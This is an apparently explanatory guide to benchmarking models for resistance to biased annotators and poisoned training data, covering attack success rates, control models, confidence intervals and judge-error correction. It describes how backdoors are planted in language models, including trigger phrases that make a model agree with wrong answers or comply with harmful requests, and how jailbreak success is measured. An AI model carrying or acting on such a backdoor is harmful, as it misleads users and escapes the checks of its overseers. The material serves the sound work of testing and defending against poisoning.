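# How to benchmark trained models for resistance to biased annotators and poisoned training data

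## What biased and poisoned labels do to a model, and why clean accuracy does not show it

Most machine-learning models learn from examples labelled by people or other models, including any that are labelled wrongly. Scattered errors mostly cancel out, but errors that lean in one direction, because an annotator is consistently prejudiced or an attacker planted them, can teach the model a rule that it keeps following after training. Benchmarks for robustness to bad labels deliberately corrupt training data, train models on it, and measure how much the corruption affects the models' behaviour. They need more than the usual measurement, accuracy on a held-out test set, because it can barely change while a model learns something harmful.

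### How labels get into a model

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, such as a restaurant review with the word "positive". Training adjusts the model to make its outputs match the labels, without checking whether the labels are true.

Chat models also learn from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as preferred. In the standard pipeline, developers collect these judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and then tune the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this pipeline step by step.

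A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. Developers usually assume that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then train the model to give the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train the chat model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference model. Corrupted preferences therefore affect the chat model directly, and testers have no separate reward model to inspect. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders more wrongly.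 If the model already favours the better response, a pair with swapped labels will therefore affect the update more at first than a correct pair. The same is true of the reward model's training loss.

### Four ways for labels to go wrong

Suppose a company pays annotators to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative.

An annotator who hits the wrong key on one review in twenty produces **random label noise**, which is labelling error that does not depend on the content of the item. An annotator who mistakes slang for rudeness may mark slangy reviews as negative even when they are positive. This is **annotator bias**, which is labelling error that goes in the same direction whenever some feature of the item, the annotator or the situation is present. Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes can also be correlated across annotators, and give the example of people who come to prefer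 evasive answers when asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints.

A biased annotator can make the wrong label more common than the right one, even when random noise with the same flip rate would not. For example, careful annotators might label a certain kind of slangy review positive 80% of the time. If random noise flips 40% of all labels, in both directions, the share of positive labels becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. "Positive" is still the more common label, and a model with enough data can still learn it. If a biased annotator instead flips 40% of only the positive labels, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and most of these reviews are now labeled negative. More data from the same annotator doesn't correct this, because it only helps the model estimate the 48% more precisely.

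**Data poisoning** is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. Some poisoning works without any special input after training. An attacker might make the model misread one particular review, or might corrupt so many labels that the classifier becomes useless. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls the first targeted poisoning and the second indiscriminate poisoning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies indiscriminate poisoning as an "availability" attack because the victim loses the use of the system.

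The remaining kind is the **backdoor**, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or a situation. In the review example, the attacker adds reviews that contain an odd but harmless phrase and labels them all positive. The model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a positive review, regardless of the rest of the text. The output the attacker wants is called the target behaviour, as is the output that an injected bias favours.

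*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an equally simple case for a language model. The model is trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, the poisoner adds a short phrase and changes the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the prompt also includes the phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

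| Corruption | Intent | Pattern in the training data | Where the damage appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | None | Errors fall anywhere, whatever the item contains | Thinly, over all inputs |
| Annotator bias | Usually none | Errors go one way and follow a feature of the item, annotator or situation | On ordinary inputs that the bias touches |
| Untriggered poisoning of one target | Deliberate | A few corrupted examples that bear on the target | On the target item |
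| Untriggered poisoning of general performance | Deliberate | Many errors, which can look just like random noise | Over all inputs |
| Backdoor | Deliberate | The target output follows a feature that ordinary data rarely or never contain | On inputs with the trigger |

Intent is the least useful of these columns for measurement. The simplest wholesale attack flips labels at random, which produces the same dataset as careless annotators would. Annotator bias and backdoors are also similar, since in both a feature of the input can go together with a wrong label. They differ mainly in how common that feature is. Slang is common in ordinary reviews, so a bias tied to it harms ordinary users every day, whereas a well-chosen trigger almost never appears by accident, so a backdoor rarely causes damage until someone adds the trigger to an input.

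### Why a compromised model passes ordinary tests

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs that carry no trigger. Random label noise lowers it noticeably for some models and barely for others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on small images of handwritten digits and, separately, of clothing, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels flipped at random. With 20% of the digit labels flipped, the accuracy of logistic regression (a linear model) fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points on either dataset.

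The same study also tested backdoors, with quite different results. Some training images were stamped with a small visible mark and all given one fixed label. Test images with the mark then received that label between 96.7% and 100% of the time, for every model, dataset and poisoning rate. On the digits, clean accuracy moved by at most 1.15 points. The study used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so a shift of about a point could be chance. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 points, on the clothing images, for a linear model with a fifth of its training data poisoned.

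Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor because the test set contains no triggers. Accuracy is an average over the test inputs, so a behaviour that none of them sets off does not affect it. Even if one test input in a thousand contained the trigger, a backdoor that worked every time could lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Attackers also have a reason to keep clean accuracy high. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe a customer who outsources the training of a network and accepts it only if it reaches a set accuracy on the customer's private images. An attacker who wants the network to be used must therefore meet that threshold. In their digit experiments, they tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and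 sometimes slightly below it. They concluded that a validation set of clean images cannot reveal the attack on its own.

In their second experiment, on American traffic signs, three backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Most customers would have accepted those results. But a breakdown by class would have shown that, in the worst of the three, accuracy on speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%.

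A biased model can do well on the test for a different reason. The test set contains plenty of the relevant inputs, but its labels may come from the same annotators as the training labels. A model then scores higher by repeating those annotators' prejudice than by resisting it.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this sort of inflation in three language-understanding datasets. They held out every example written by a group of five annotators, trained on everyone else's, and compared the score with that from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 points. The held-out groups were tiny (the one with the 23-point drop had about 44 questions), and on the other two datasets accuracy fell in only about half the cases. To check whether the most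 productive annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of each one's examples into the training set. On OpenBookQA and one of the other datasets, accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar with the annotators' habits and that the questions were not simply hard.

These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, so the model was learning their phrasing along with any habits of judgement. The same problem can affect data from people who only label, because a random split puts the same people's habits in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommend using separate annotators for the test set. A robustness benchmark needs a slightly stronger safeguard, gold labels, which are test labels from a source that does not share the injected bias. Without them, backdoor behaviour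 can add to the reported score. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes cases where this could happen because the benchmark's own labels carried the attacker's corruption.

### From spam filters to language models

The early targets were e-mail filters that kept learning from their users' mail. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed attacks published in 2004 and 2005, including two of his own. Most of them added words to spam to get it past a filter, and only some were designed to corrupt what the filter learned.

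The clearest early example of the latter is *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). Stern, Mason and Shepherd added everyday English words to spam so that a filter trained on it would treat those words as signs of spam. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67%, while the share of spam that the filter caught rose from 99.6% to 100%. Anyone watching only the second figure would have thought the filter had improved. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006, two years after the spam experiment.

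Backdoors came to prominence with 2017 work on image networks by Gu and colleagues. They stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Many more attacks followed, but researchers tended to test each new method in their own way. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that reported success depended heavily on the details of the test, so they built the first unified benchmark, described in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021).

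That benchmark covered image classifiers, as did most of the literature at the time. Language models added new kinds of training data that an attacker could corrupt. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that a malicious annotator could plant a backdoor by preferring harmful responses whenever a certain phrase appeared, though they thought it unclear how feasible this was. By 2026 researchers were poisoning pretraining text and tracking the backdoor through the later stages of training.

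### Corrupt, train, compare

Ordinary accuracy is unreliable, so the benchmark builder has to know in advance what damage to look for, and the easiest way is to cause it deliberately. The builder takes a dataset with trustworthy labels and corrupts it by a recorded rule, within a fixed poison budget (the number or share of examples the attacker may change or add). The builder then trains one model on the corrupted data and a control model on the original data, using the same training procedure. Both models are given the same tests, some with the trigger or biased feature and some without.

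Backdoor comparisons rely mainly on three metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it shows that behaviour. Clean accuracy indicates whether the model still performs its ordinary task.

The control model is the part people are most tempted to skip, because it can double the cost of training. The traffic-sign experiment shows why it matters. In one version of the attack, a sticker was supposed to make the poisoned network misread any sign, and accuracy on signs with the sticker was 1.3%. But the sticker also lowered the accuracy of the control, an unpoisoned network trained on signs without stickers, from 90% to 82%. Some of the poisoned network's errors therefore came from the sticker itself rather than the poisoning, and nobody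 could have told how many without the control.

The control matters more for some target behaviours than for others. Language models sometimes agree with a user's wrong suggestion without any poisoning, so an unpoisoned model might well score above zero in the Lima and Quito example. A very specific target behaviour is less likely to appear by accident. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), control models trained through the same pipeline had an ASR of 0.0% at every size and training stage, and their ordinary capability matched that of the poisoned models. After the later training stages, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output on at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Each size had only one control run, but because the control ASR was zero throughout, any success on triggered prompts can safely be attributed to the poison.

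The same design works for annotator bias. The feature that sets off the bias replaces the trigger, the control model trains on the uncorrupted labels, and gold labels are the standard for correct answers.

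## Computing attack success and trigger rates

Attack success rate (ASR), false trigger rate and clean accuracy are all shares of a test set, so they are easy to calculate. It is harder to decide which inputs to count and what qualifies as the target behaviour. Researchers make these decisions differently, so the same model can get very different scores.

### The three formulas

If plain inputs are those without the trigger, the three metrics are:

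- ASR = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs
- False trigger rate = plain inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all plain inputs
- Clean accuracy = plain inputs that the model answers correctly ÷ all plain inputs

Preference data need attack success and stealthiness scores of their own, which come later.

Testers get their plain inputs in two ways. One is to remove the trigger from each triggered input, as in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which uses the same 100 prompts in both forms. Topic and phrasing are then identical, so if the behaviour disappears with the trigger, the topic can't have caused it. The other way is to use ordinary traffic, which is closer to what users would experience. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false trigger rates between 0.1% and 1.2% in tests with 1,000 triggered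 queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones. The larger plain set helps measure rates this low, since 0.1% of 5,000 is only five queries.

Clean accuracy and the false trigger rate usually measure different things, since a model can make many ordinary mistakes without showing the target behaviour. But sometimes one determines the other. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Their inputs without the trigger are also harmful requests, and a refusal counts as correct, so clean accuracy is 100% minus the false trigger rate. GPT-2, an old and small language model, had an ASR of 95.2% and a clean accuracy of 78.9%, which means it complied with about a fifth of the harmful requests that had no trigger. We can't tell whether the poisoning caused this without a control.

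### Which inputs to count

Testers usually leave out inputs whose correct answer is already the target. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) added the trigger to every test image outside the target class and computed ASR on those images. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten equally common classes. If they had included the target class, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have had an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the images belong to that class. A backdoor that worked on half of the other images would have had an ASR of 55% (0.9 × 50% + 10%) instead of 50%.

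*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses a different definition. It keeps every image and subtracts the share whose true label is already the target. The same half-working backdoor then scores 45%, and a perfect one scores 90%. The difference hardly matters with ten classes, but with two equally common classes, such as positive and negative reviews, a perfect backdoor scores 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second. Scores under the two definitions are therefore not comparable without conversion.

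Tests of language models need the same exclusion. In the Lima and Quito example, a prompt in which the user suggests Lima is useless for measuring ASR, because the model gives the same output whether it is agreeing with the user or answering correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* therefore defines success as the model following a wrong suggestion.

When the poisoning targets a single item, each trained model gives only one success or failure, so measuring a success rate requires repeating the whole attack. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) ran 20 trials for each setting, each with a new randomly chosen target and a separately poisoned and trained model, and reported the share that succeeded. They chose targets at random because these attacks tend to work better when the target's true class is related to the class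 the attacker wants, so hand-picking targets could easily make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

### Subtracting the control model

The traffic-sign sticker lowered even the control's accuracy, and a raw ASR includes such effects. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these effects can be. The backdoors were added to image classifiers by editing weights instead of poisoning data, but ASR is measured the same way. The triggers are faint patterns optimised to push an image from one class towards another, so they can also fool an unmodified model. On the same triggered images, ASR ranged from 85% to 100% for the backdoored models and from 0% to 96% for the clean ones.

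The highest raw attack success rate (ASR), 100%, came from a pair of tissue types on which the clean model already scored 96%, so the backdoor added only 4 points. On a pair of blood-cell types, the backdoored model scored 89% and the clean model 0%. The first backdoor therefore ranks higher by raw ASR, but the second ranks far higher by the difference from the clean model. The tissue pair is a poor test because a clean score of 96% leaves almost no room to detect a backdoor's effect. It's better to choose a target behaviour that the clean model rarely shows.

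In a hypothetical example, a tester runs a poisoned language model and a control on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 plain prompts, and counts the responses that show the target behaviour.

| | Triggered prompts | Plain prompts | Triggered minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 640 (64.0%) | 15 (1.5%) | 62.5 points |
| Control model | 40 (4.0%) | 12 (1.2%) | 2.8 points |
| Poisoned minus control | 60.0 points | 0.3 points | 59.7 points |

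The ASR is 64.0% and the false trigger rate is 1.5%. The control also shows the behaviour on 4.0% of triggered prompts, so the poison accounts for 60.0 percentage points of the ASR. On plain prompts, the poison accounts for 0.3 points most times the prompts are run. The next part shows that this difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

The bottom-right figure, 59.7 points, is the part of the effect that needs both the poison and the trigger. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-by-two design, with a clean or poisoned model and a plain or triggered input. It measures the gap between the model's internal scores for the attacker's label and for the true label, which is more sensitive than counting outputs. It then subtracts the change the trigger causes in the clean model's gap from the change it causes in the poisoned model's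 gap. With a phrase as the trigger, the gap moved by 18.7 in total, of which the trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and the combination for 18.2.

The 60.0 and the 59.7 are nearly equal in the invented example, but the two figures can differ widely. If the poisoned model had shown the behaviour on 300 plain prompts instead of 15, the 60.0 would not change, while the 59.7 would fall to 31.2 points. The poison would then have made the model worse in general, and almost half of its effect on triggered prompts would not depend on the trigger.

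The report should still include the raw rates, because a difference of 60 points could mean 64% against 4% or 100% against 40%, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would want to know which.

### Intervals, and what zero firings allow

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n inputs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It behaves badly near 0% and 100%, where false trigger rates and strong backdoors usually are. With no firings at all its width is zero, as though the tester had proved that the behaviour never occurs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

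(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes, after tests on synthetic and real evaluation data. For rates in the middle of the range, the choice of interval makes little difference. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2% for 264 successes in 300, which is slightly wider and lower than the textbook interval.

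For the invented example, the Wilson intervals are 61.0% to 66.9% for the ASR and 0.9% to 2.5% for the false trigger rate. The difference from the control is 60.0 points, plus or minus 3.2, on triggered prompts and 0.3 points, plus or minus 1.0, on plain prompts. The poison may therefore have caused anywhere from no false triggers to just over one per hundred plain prompts.

Those last two margins are calculated as if each model had answered a separate sample of prompts. If both models answered the same prompts, the tester can get a smaller margin by using only the prompts on which they disagreed. Suppose 10 of the plain prompts set off both models, 5 set off only the poisoned one and 2 set off only the control. The difference is still 0.3 points, but the margin shrinks to about 0.5 points.

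Suppose the poisoned model had not fired on any of the 1,000 plain prompts. If its true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives roughly the same bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, just under 0.4%. For a service that answers a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 false triggers daily. Getting the bound down to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 plain prompts without a firing, and the bound only covers prompts like the ones in the test.

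Success rates are much less certain when they come from few trials. Geiping and colleagues' strongest attack on models trained from scratch succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%), which gives a Wilson interval of 70% to 97%. When all 20 trials had the same outcome, the ordinary standard error would have been zero, so they reported a worst-case value of 5.59 percentage points instead. The Wilson interval for 20 successes in 20 trials is 84% to 100%.

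These intervals are accurate only if the inputs are independent. But test builders often write a few dozen templates and fill in the blanks, and prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If 50 templates produce 20 prompts each and the correlation within a template is 0.2, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 208 independent ones.

### Variation between training runs

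A confidence interval computed over prompts applies to only one trained model. It excludes the variation from retraining with a different random seed, which for language models is often the larger source of uncertainty.

*PoisonForge* (2026), a poisoning benchmark for language models, includes a test of variation between seeds on three mid-sized models, with three seeds each. The seed determined which poisoned examples went into the training data. Over 48 combinations of model and attack, the median standard error between seeds was 5.1 points, while the standard error from testing on 1,000 prompts is at most 1.6 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval at that median is about 22 points either way. The spread was much wider in a few combinations, such as one with a mean ASR of 63.7% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The benchmark's main findings held for every seed, but a ranking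 of two attacks 10 points apart would be unreliable.

Some backdoors are more stable across seeds. When *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained image classifiers with five seeds, both ASR and clean accuracy varied by less than half a point for three well-known attacks. Those attacks poisoned 5% of the data, which was probably enough for them to work nearly every time regardless of the seed. Seeds are likely to matter most when an attack only partly works, which is also when a benchmark is most informative.

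A single run can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a first sweep with one seed showed ASR jumping from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples, the same rate as the unpoisoned control, to 100% with 25. This could be a sharp threshold or a gradual rise that the single run hid by chance, so the researchers ran a finer sweep with several seeds. Each seed controlled the choice of poisoned examples, the initial weights and the order of the training data together, so the sweep can measure the total variation but can't show which of the three is responsible.

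The control also needs several seeds. In Eggen and colleagues' experiments, the clean models for one pair of classes averaged 53% on triggered images over ten seeds, with a 95% interval of 30 points either way. A tester who trained only one control could have subtracted a baseline far from that average. On a limited budget, it's usually better to train more models and test each on fewer prompts. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 prompts halves a sampling error of 1.6 points but doesn't reduce the error from variation between seeds.

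### One sample or many

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the target behaviour on one try and not on the next. Evaluators therefore have to decide how many tries to allow.

Suppose a tester takes one response per prompt and finds an ASR of 8%. If every prompt fires 8% of the time, independently on each try, the chance that at least one of K responses fires is 1 − (1 − 0.08)^K, or about 93% for 32 responses. But if 8% of prompts always fire and the rest never do, the figure stays at 8% after 32 responses. Any other mix of firing rates that averages 8% gives a result between 8% and 93%, and the tester can't tell where from the single-sample ASR alone.

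Most of the evidence on this comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request, any of which could count as a success, while the second had only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

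They also sampled Llama 2, an open-weight chat model, 49 times per request under each of 49 settings. The single-sample success rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. As temperature rose, many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed, so the average barely changed.

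Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each without a jailbreak. A judge model labeled at least one answer harmful for half of the requests, whereas it had labeled none harmful in their main benchmark.

Repeated sampling raises the control's score too. In the invented example, the control showed the target behaviour on 4% of triggered prompts. If every prompt had that chance on each sample, the control would show the behaviour at least once in 32 samples on 73% of prompts. The poisoned model can't score above 100%, so the gap would fall from 60 points to at most 27. False trigger rates also rise with repeated sampling. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attacker's output appeared without a trigger in at most 0.02% of single samples, but for 0.7% of prompts over 32 samples. The control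 and the plain prompts therefore need the same number of samples as the triggered prompts.

A stricter measure counts a prompt only if it produces the behaviour consistently across repeated evaluations. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines ASR this way for jailbreaks, and warns that the rate can drop sharply as evaluations increase from 1 to 10, because prompts that succeeded by luck no longer count.

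Which figure to use depends on how people will use the model:

- If each user gets one response, as with an ordinary chatbot or a content filter, the single-sample rate is the right one. Multiplied by the number of prompts, it gives the expected number of bad responses.
- If an attacker can resubmit a prompt until it works, or if one bad action out of many is enough to do damage, as with an agent that retries failed steps, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one firing in K tries. K should match the number of tries the system really allows.
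- If the system generates several responses and takes a majority vote, the tester should run the vote and score its result.
- If the system always picks the most likely next word, repeated samples are identical and the distinction disappears.

Saving every response with its prompt is the easiest way to keep all of these options available. If c of the n saved responses to a prompt fired, the chance that a random draw of K of those n contains at least one firing is 1 − C(n − c, K)/C(n, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this over prompts gives the many-sample rate for any K up to n. The same data can be used to check whether the firings are spread thinly across prompts or concentrated in a few.

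### Scoring free text

With a classifier, checking for the target behaviour means comparing two labels. With a chat model, someone or something has to read the response.

String matching is enough when the target is a fixed piece of text. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses paraphrases. It is much less reliable when the target is a kind of behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and the tester only checks that phrases like "I cannot help" are absent. Nguyen and colleagues scored jailbreaks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model with written scoring instructions gave 2.7%. When they read 50 final responses from one of the three models, they found that 31 had just translated the request back into English,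 without refusing or giving a harmful answer.

Which judge is strictest depends on the jailbreak. For another jailbreak, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the language model found a 37.3% success rate and the classifier found no successes. Without responses labelled by people, we can't tell which result was more accurate.

An attack can also succeed partially. The language model judges whether a response is a refusal and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and anything else scores (s + c − 2)/8. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success, so a response rated 3 and 3 fails with a score of exactly 0.5, while one rated 3 and 4 passes. If many responses score near the threshold, a small change in how the judge rates responses can change the ASR substantially, so the average score is worth reporting alongside it.

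Some target behaviours can be measured without a success threshold. One backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a model produce gibberish. The researchers had the model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is) of the results. A large rise with the trigger shows that the backdoor works, and the size of the rise measures how well.

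### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Any judge makes two kinds of error, missing real cases and flagging innocent ones. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent responses that it leaves alone. If the true rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, and 76% and 84% on the second. A tester who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would have no reason to doubt the 14-point gap.

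Turning the formula round gives a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity on a set of responses that people have also labelled, and then computing

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Correcting for its errors raises the poisoned model's ASR from 64.0% to 70.1%, lowers the control's from 4.0% to 1.1%, and widens the difference from 60.0 to 69.0 points. Subtracting the control's ASR already removes the effect of innocent responses that the judge flags, provided it flags them at the same rate for both models. The uncorrected difference is still too small because the judge's errors multiply every real difference by 0.87.

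The same correction turns the false trigger rate of 1.5% into a negative number. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of innocent responses should have flagged about 30 of the 1,000, but this one flagged 15. Either its specificity on plain prompts is higher than estimated, or the low count is due to chance. For rates this low, it makes more sense to read all 27 flagged responses by hand, plus a random sample of the rest.

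The correction is also uncertain, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues give an example with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity and a measured rate of 30%. Even with an unlimited number of test responses, the tester needs about 200 human-labelled ones to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They suggest labelling a small pilot set, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind of response contributes more to the uncertainty.

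A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate (ASR) more when an attack samples many responses per prompt. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent responses, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 32 innocent responses on about 28% of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several jailbreaks, and one that relies on repeated sampling had the highest ASR but fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really were harmful.

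A benchmark that uses a model as judge should therefore publish the judge's error rates separately for the poisoned model and the control, and for triggered and plain prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reports should state whether a rate is raw or corrected, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. It also advises against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. These steps help little if the judge shares the injected bias, a problem covered in the section on test labels and judges.

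## Choosing how much data to corrupt and at which training stage

A trained model's attack success rate (ASR) depends on how much data the simulated attacker could corrupt and at which training stage. Changing either can move the ASR from almost zero to nearly 100%, so a benchmark has to set both before anyone uses it to compare attacks or defences.

### What to fix about the attacker

The builder should write down four things before corrupting any data:

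- What the attacker can change. Some attackers can only flip labels, while others can edit inputs within a limit, replace whole examples or add new ones. For a backdoor, the rules should also say where the trigger can appear at test time. A trigger in the user's own request is a different situation from one on a web page that the model reads.
- What the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the exact model that the victim will start from. In a black-box test, the attacker has to prepare the poison using some other model, or none.
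- Which stage the attacker reaches. Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Fine-tuning examples and preference pairs often come from contractors, so the attacker would have to work for one or compromise one.
- The poison budget, for each stage the attacker can reach.

The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* can add documents making up as much as 0.1% of the pretraining text, inserted at random positions. They don't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, or the finished model's prompt format. An attack that works under these limits is more worrying than one that needs a copy of the victim's model.

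A realistic budget is harder to determine. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, which their benchmark uses. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Someone who controlled one such source might corrupt a tenth of one class, or 0.01% of the images in a dataset with 1,000 classes. For web text, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset.

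### How published attacks fared under one set of rules

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four published attacks on image classifiers, each in roughly its original setting. Two make the model misclassify one chosen image, and the other two plant backdoors. In 100 trials of each attack, success rates ranged from 69% to 92%.

The researchers then changed one detail at a time, though none of the changes was meant as a defence. Adding standard data normalisation and augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) cut one backdoor's success rate from 86% to 1%. Using a more modern victim network cut the success rate of one single-image attack from 92% to 4%. The same attack's success rate fell to 7% when the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

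Their benchmark has two training modes. In transfer learning, the victim freezes a network pretrained on other images and trains only a final layer on 2,500 new ones, 25 of them poisoned. In training from scratch, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The attacker may change each pixel of a poisoned image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The targets are chosen at random with a fixed seed, so every attack is tested on the same ones.

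| Attack | Close to the original setting | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (one image) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (one image) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Two newer attacks did better, but neither was best in every test. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time in the white-box transfer test but 2.3% of the time when the model was trained from scratch, where Witches' Brew reached 26%. On a second image dataset, TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better from scratch, with 44% against 32% for Witches' Brew, but with only 25 trials per attack, that gap could be due to chance.

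The low scores in the table come from attackers who had to leave the labels alone and keep their changes almost invisible, so the scores don't show that poisoning rarely works in general. Khan and Abusaqer's attacker, who could stamp a visible mark on the images and relabel them, succeeded at least 96.7% of the time.

### Why a fixed percentage misleads

Most of the attack papers had stated the budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a percentage was enough to describe the budget by poisoning exactly 1% of datasets ranging from 500 to 50,000 images, so the number of poisoned images ranged from 5 to 500.

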